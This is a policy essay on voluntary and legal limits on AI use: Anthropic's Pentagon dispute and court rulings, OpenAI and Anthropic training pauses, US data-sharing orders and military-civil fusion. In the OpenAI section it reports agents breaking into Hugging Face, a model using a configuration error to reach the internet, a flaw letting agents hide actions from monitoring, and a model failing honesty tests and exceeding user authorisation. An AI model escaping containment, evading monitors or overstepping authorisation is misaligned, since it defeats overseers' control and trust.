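In the same month, Anthropic refused to give up two other limits. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

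Those terms mattered a great deal because the military was using Claude for more than administrative work. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that Claude played a part in the US raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the fighting with Iran.

In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth labelled the company a *supply chain risk* in two notices, each under a different law. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the defence department.

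Anthropic challenged the notices in different courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one, ruling that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. She concluded that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

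The Washington case depended on how the court read a law covering the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier's good intentions make no difference. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared a change to Claude's design that would stop it from doing authorised work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

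Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the full court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are few to base a prediction on.

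OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the government's break with Anthropic in February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's two concerns and asked the department to offer the same terms to every company. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. These limits look at least as strict as the ones Anthropic wanted.

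The two companies' limits may differ in who decides doubtful cases. OpenAI's released contract wording bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Forethought points out that these weapons are subject only to a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. Even if so, the department may still have a lot of room to interpret those rules.

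OpenAI's decision to sign made Claude easier to replace, as one would expect if a rival can take whatever a more restrictive firm gives up. But Claude had reportedly been the only frontier model on the department's classified networks, and the move took months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September, about six months after the notices, that the department had nearly finished the move. The department was also starting to use frontier models tuned for military work. It could have switched much sooner if a second supplier had already been running on those networks.

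Anthropic's direct loss was small relative to its revenue. Its 2025 agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million, about 1.2 per cent of the $16.29 billion it took in during the first half of 2026. It also lost sales to defence contractors, but nobody has published a figure for them. The ruling in Washington did not stop civilian agencies from buying Claude. In December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted security teams in the US public sector could use Claude Mythos 5.2 on a government-only section of Amazon's cloud. Approved customers can also use it there for work covered by American arms export rules.

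The majority's reasoning should worry any state that relies on its suppliers to limit how AI is used. A limit that Anthropic trains into Claude protects citizens from some misuse, but the department saw the same limit as evidence that a private company could make a military system fail when it was needed. Both concerns are reasonable. A state can ease the department's concern without punishing anybody by buying from several suppliers, so that no single company can stop an operation. A firm that refused to connect its military and civilian systems could find itself in Anthropic's position, with the government treating the refusal as the security risk.

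### Pauses and a cancelled model at OpenAI

Firms have also accepted some delays and restrictions that no law required. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it withheld the most advanced cybersecurity functions from ordinary customers.

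In another pause, OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It restarted both on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while earlier press coverage dates it to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 29 days by the first date and 11 by the second.

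OpenAI now trains these models without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting training, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it says it repaired the flaws they found. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator has checked the repairs.

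In late September OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers expecting a new model in October thus waited 17 to 47 days longer.

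In each of these cases, OpenAI stopped for weeks after something had visibly gone wrong, then carried on. This is evidence that a firm in a close race can absorb a short delay. Keeping systems separate would be different, because a firm would bear the costs every year, including the many years in which nothing goes wrong.

### Anthropic's delay

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

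In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) described new principles for legislation and the measures Anthropic had taken on its own. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

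Simple arithmetic supports him. If a firm leads its closest rival by three months, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. Amodei places Chinese developers six to twelve months behind, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A delay also loses more progress when development is faster. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay in 2026 loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

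Some of Anthropic's other measures come closer to separating systems than any of its pledges about use. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. Earlier in the year it ran its computing as one shared resource, which kept idle chips to a minimum, and it has now chosen to give up part of that saving. It is doing so to prevent the theft of weights and research secrets, but a hospital's requests and an army's could still run on the same cluster. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects.

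Another measure separates two uses of the same model by time. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that such a rule is only a request. A ministry that let its benefits system answer "permitted" questions from the army would have the same problem, because the staff who want an answer would often be the ones who decide whether a question is permitted.

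Tech Trenches is also critical of the delay. Outsiders did not see the original date in November and will not see the day that training starts. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October prospectus, and Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 all came out on schedule during the autumn. Tech Trenches still accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Securities law therefore gave outsiders a reason to believe a voluntary promise that they could not check.

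Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the essay.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, soon become much more interested in the practice. Altman's promise on evaluators fits this account, but promises are easy to make, and the story about recruits comes from Amodei, whose company benefits from it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that Anthropic's strategy puts it in both races, because building the strongest models it can also pushes its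 rivals to build faster. Looking at the record, thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, finds the delay far too small. He believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and wants binding rules because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. He proposes, for example, that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

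Anthropic's written promises were a poor guide to what it did. In February it gave up its formal duty to pause, but in November it delayed a training run even though no remaining pledge required it to.

### Governments that remove barriers

Law and habit keep much of US agencies' data separate, and in March 2025 Trump signed an executive order against such "information silos". It requires agency heads to give the president's designated officials prompt access to all unclassified records, data and software, and to let agencies share and combine those records. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that hindered sharing. The order is also meant to give the federal government access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated reasons are fraud, duplication and inefficiency, and it doesn't mention AI or foreign rivals.

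Unions and a retirees' organisation sued over the merging of data. They sought to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk first led, out of Social Security records. A judge in Maryland blocked the access, but the Supreme Court restored it in June 2025 while the case went on. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the Maryland court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. By then the access had lasted for months, and courts cannot reliably retrieve data that someone has already copied.

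Tax records have somewhat stronger protection because a specific law keeps them confidential except for listed purposes. In April 2025 the tax service agreed to help immigration officers find people, and in May a judge declined to stop the agreement. The officers later asked for the addresses of almost 1.3 million people and received about 47,000. In November another judge blocked the practice as unlawful. Because the law is narrow and names its exceptions, the second judge had a definite rule to apply. Britain's ring-fencing rules are similarly precise, but the phrase "engaged principally" in Glass–Steagall was vague enough that American bank regulators could loosen the law for years.

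The order makes AI systems easier to merge, although it does not merge any itself. An agency can connect an AI agent to combined records far more easily than to twenty separate databases, each with its own permissions.

The Pentagon is trying something similar within the armed forces. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring general models to about three million military and civilian staff. It began with Google's Gemini and later added models from other companies. The department gives up some separation between functions by using one system for many kinds of work, but it can still choose among models with different weights.

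Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. It states that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, requires offices that refuse a data request to justify the refusal quickly to senior officials, and calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a model. The contract requirement applied to all suppliers, so Anthropic's dispute was the first major test of a general policy. The strategy also presents military AI as a race with foreign adversaries, which makes the Pentagon's policy a much better example of competitive pressure than the order on civilian data.

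China began to join its civilian and military technology before the current race to build large models. Its leaders made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015, and their 2017 plan for AI called for civilian and military users to share technology with each other. Chinese military procurement documents from 2025 name DeepSeek's models, which civilian firms and offices also use. However, systems can share a supplier or a set of weights without being connected, and Chinese ministries and companies have their own reasons to guard their data. The policy is good evidence that China doesn't plan to develop separate models for its army and its economy, but weak evidence about whether its military and welfare systems exchange anything.

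American officials often cite military-civil fusion as a reason to move faster. But the strategy is several years older than ChatGPT, so its timing does not suggest that fear of American language models caused it. A government may want to combine civilian and military resources simply because it is cheaper or gives its leaders more control.

### Limits that remain

The Privacy Act of 1974 still forbids US agencies to disclose a person's records to other agencies without consent unless an exception applies. A 1988 amendment requires agencies to have a written agreement before they match certain databases by computer, and to verify the result independently before they cut someone's benefits. These rules are the closest American law comes to requiring functional separation. They cover data about individuals, so they would not stop a government from using one base model everywhere. The exceptions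 are also broad enough that officials and judges often disagree about them.

Military AI has fewer limits of this kind. Forethought notes that no specific rule governs the military's use of general-purpose systems. It also doubts that companies can police how the government uses their systems, partly because contracts often require them to keep no data. Congress could add rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. Even Forethought prefers safeguards that do not slow adoption much, arguing that protecting a democracy is worth little if that democracy loses to a foreign rival.

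In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provides for no inspections or penalties, and outsiders cannot tell whether both sides are complying, but neither government has publicly withdrawn it. Each has a strong reason of its own to comply, because a nuclear war started by a false alarm would destroy the country that launched first as well as its enemy. Keeping the final choice also barely slows a president, who needs several minutes to decide anyway, whereas having to approve every exchange between supply and targeting systems would slow a commander all day.

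Since then the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomes these steps in a footnote to his November essay. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy, urged caution about such talks and advised negotiators to think hard about what they get in return for what they share. With a hotline, the two countries would need to share very little, and neither would have to change how it builds or connects its own systems.

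### Comparing the cases

| Limit | Voluntary or legal | What rivals did | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on military use | voluntary | Google still ruled out weapons work | some security work suits its mission | OpenAI loosened the ban in January 2024 |
| Google's ban on weapons work | voluntary | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had begun some military work | global competition | Google dropped the ban in February 2025 |
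| Anthropic's pledge to pause | voluntary | kept training new models | a lone pause would help less careful firms | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | voluntary, in a contract | OpenAI signed with limits that look similar | surveillance and autonomous weapons | Anthropic kept the limits and lost defence work |
| OpenAI's training pauses | voluntary | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 | security incidents | training resumed |
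| Restricted cyber functions in GPT-6 Astra | voluntary | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos | risk of misuse | approved users get more access |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | voluntary | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | the model exceeded its authorisation | GPT-6.2 came out in November 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | voluntary | OpenAI promised the same | independent checks on safety | Anthropic has begun working with them |
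| Anthropic's delay in pre-training | voluntary | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 | a higher safety standard | continues until at least January 2027 |
| Barriers between US agencies' data | legal and administrative | not a factor in the order | fraud and duplication, for removing them | weaker, with courts divided |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | joint statement, not binding | both states agreed | the risks of military AI | neither state has withdrawn |

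Counting the rows would be a bad way to estimate how often limits fail, because journalists rarely report that a company kept a promise for another year. Suppose that firms drop a share d of their limits, and that the press covers a dropped limit with probability a and a kept one with probability b. The share of dropped limits among those that readers hear about is

d·a / (d·a + (1 − d)·b)

News coverage can make firms seem to drop their limits more often than they do. If firms drop a quarter of their limits, and the press covers every dropped limit but only a fifth of the kept ones, 62.5 per cent of the limits in the news are dropped ones. Publicity can also distort the record in the other direction, because firms announce their sacrifices, as Anthropic did eleven days after its shares began trading, and keep quiet about the times they decided against making one. A limit may also have survived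 only because no customer asked the firm to break it.

Competition is also hard to separate from other causes. Revenue explains OpenAI's change in 2024 at least as well as pressure from rivals does. Google and the Pentagon both cited foreign competition, but an executive who wants a defence contract or an official who wants more authority has a strong reason to mention China. Changes in belief can also loosen or tighten limits. OpenAI came to think that some military work was good for the world, while Amodei became convinced during 2026 that his industry was moving too fast.

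Comparing firms under the same pressure gives slightly better evidence. In February 2026 the same customer made the same demand of OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week, and only OpenAI signed. If competition determined the result, both should have signed. Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was a small part of its income, and its staff and other customers may have valued the refusal. A small supplier with one large military customer would have found refusing much harder.

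The heaviest pressure on Anthropic came from the government. In the race model, a penalty on integration can lead two rivals to keep their systems separate. Hegseth instead penalised the firm that kept a limit, which would push firms to give way even if no rival were gaining on them. But the state can also encourage restraint. At the end of September the White House persuaded six technology companies to sign a voluntary accord that includes outside auditors, and Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A supplier's promise to keep military and civilian systems apart would therefore depend heavily on whether its largest government customer wanted them apart.
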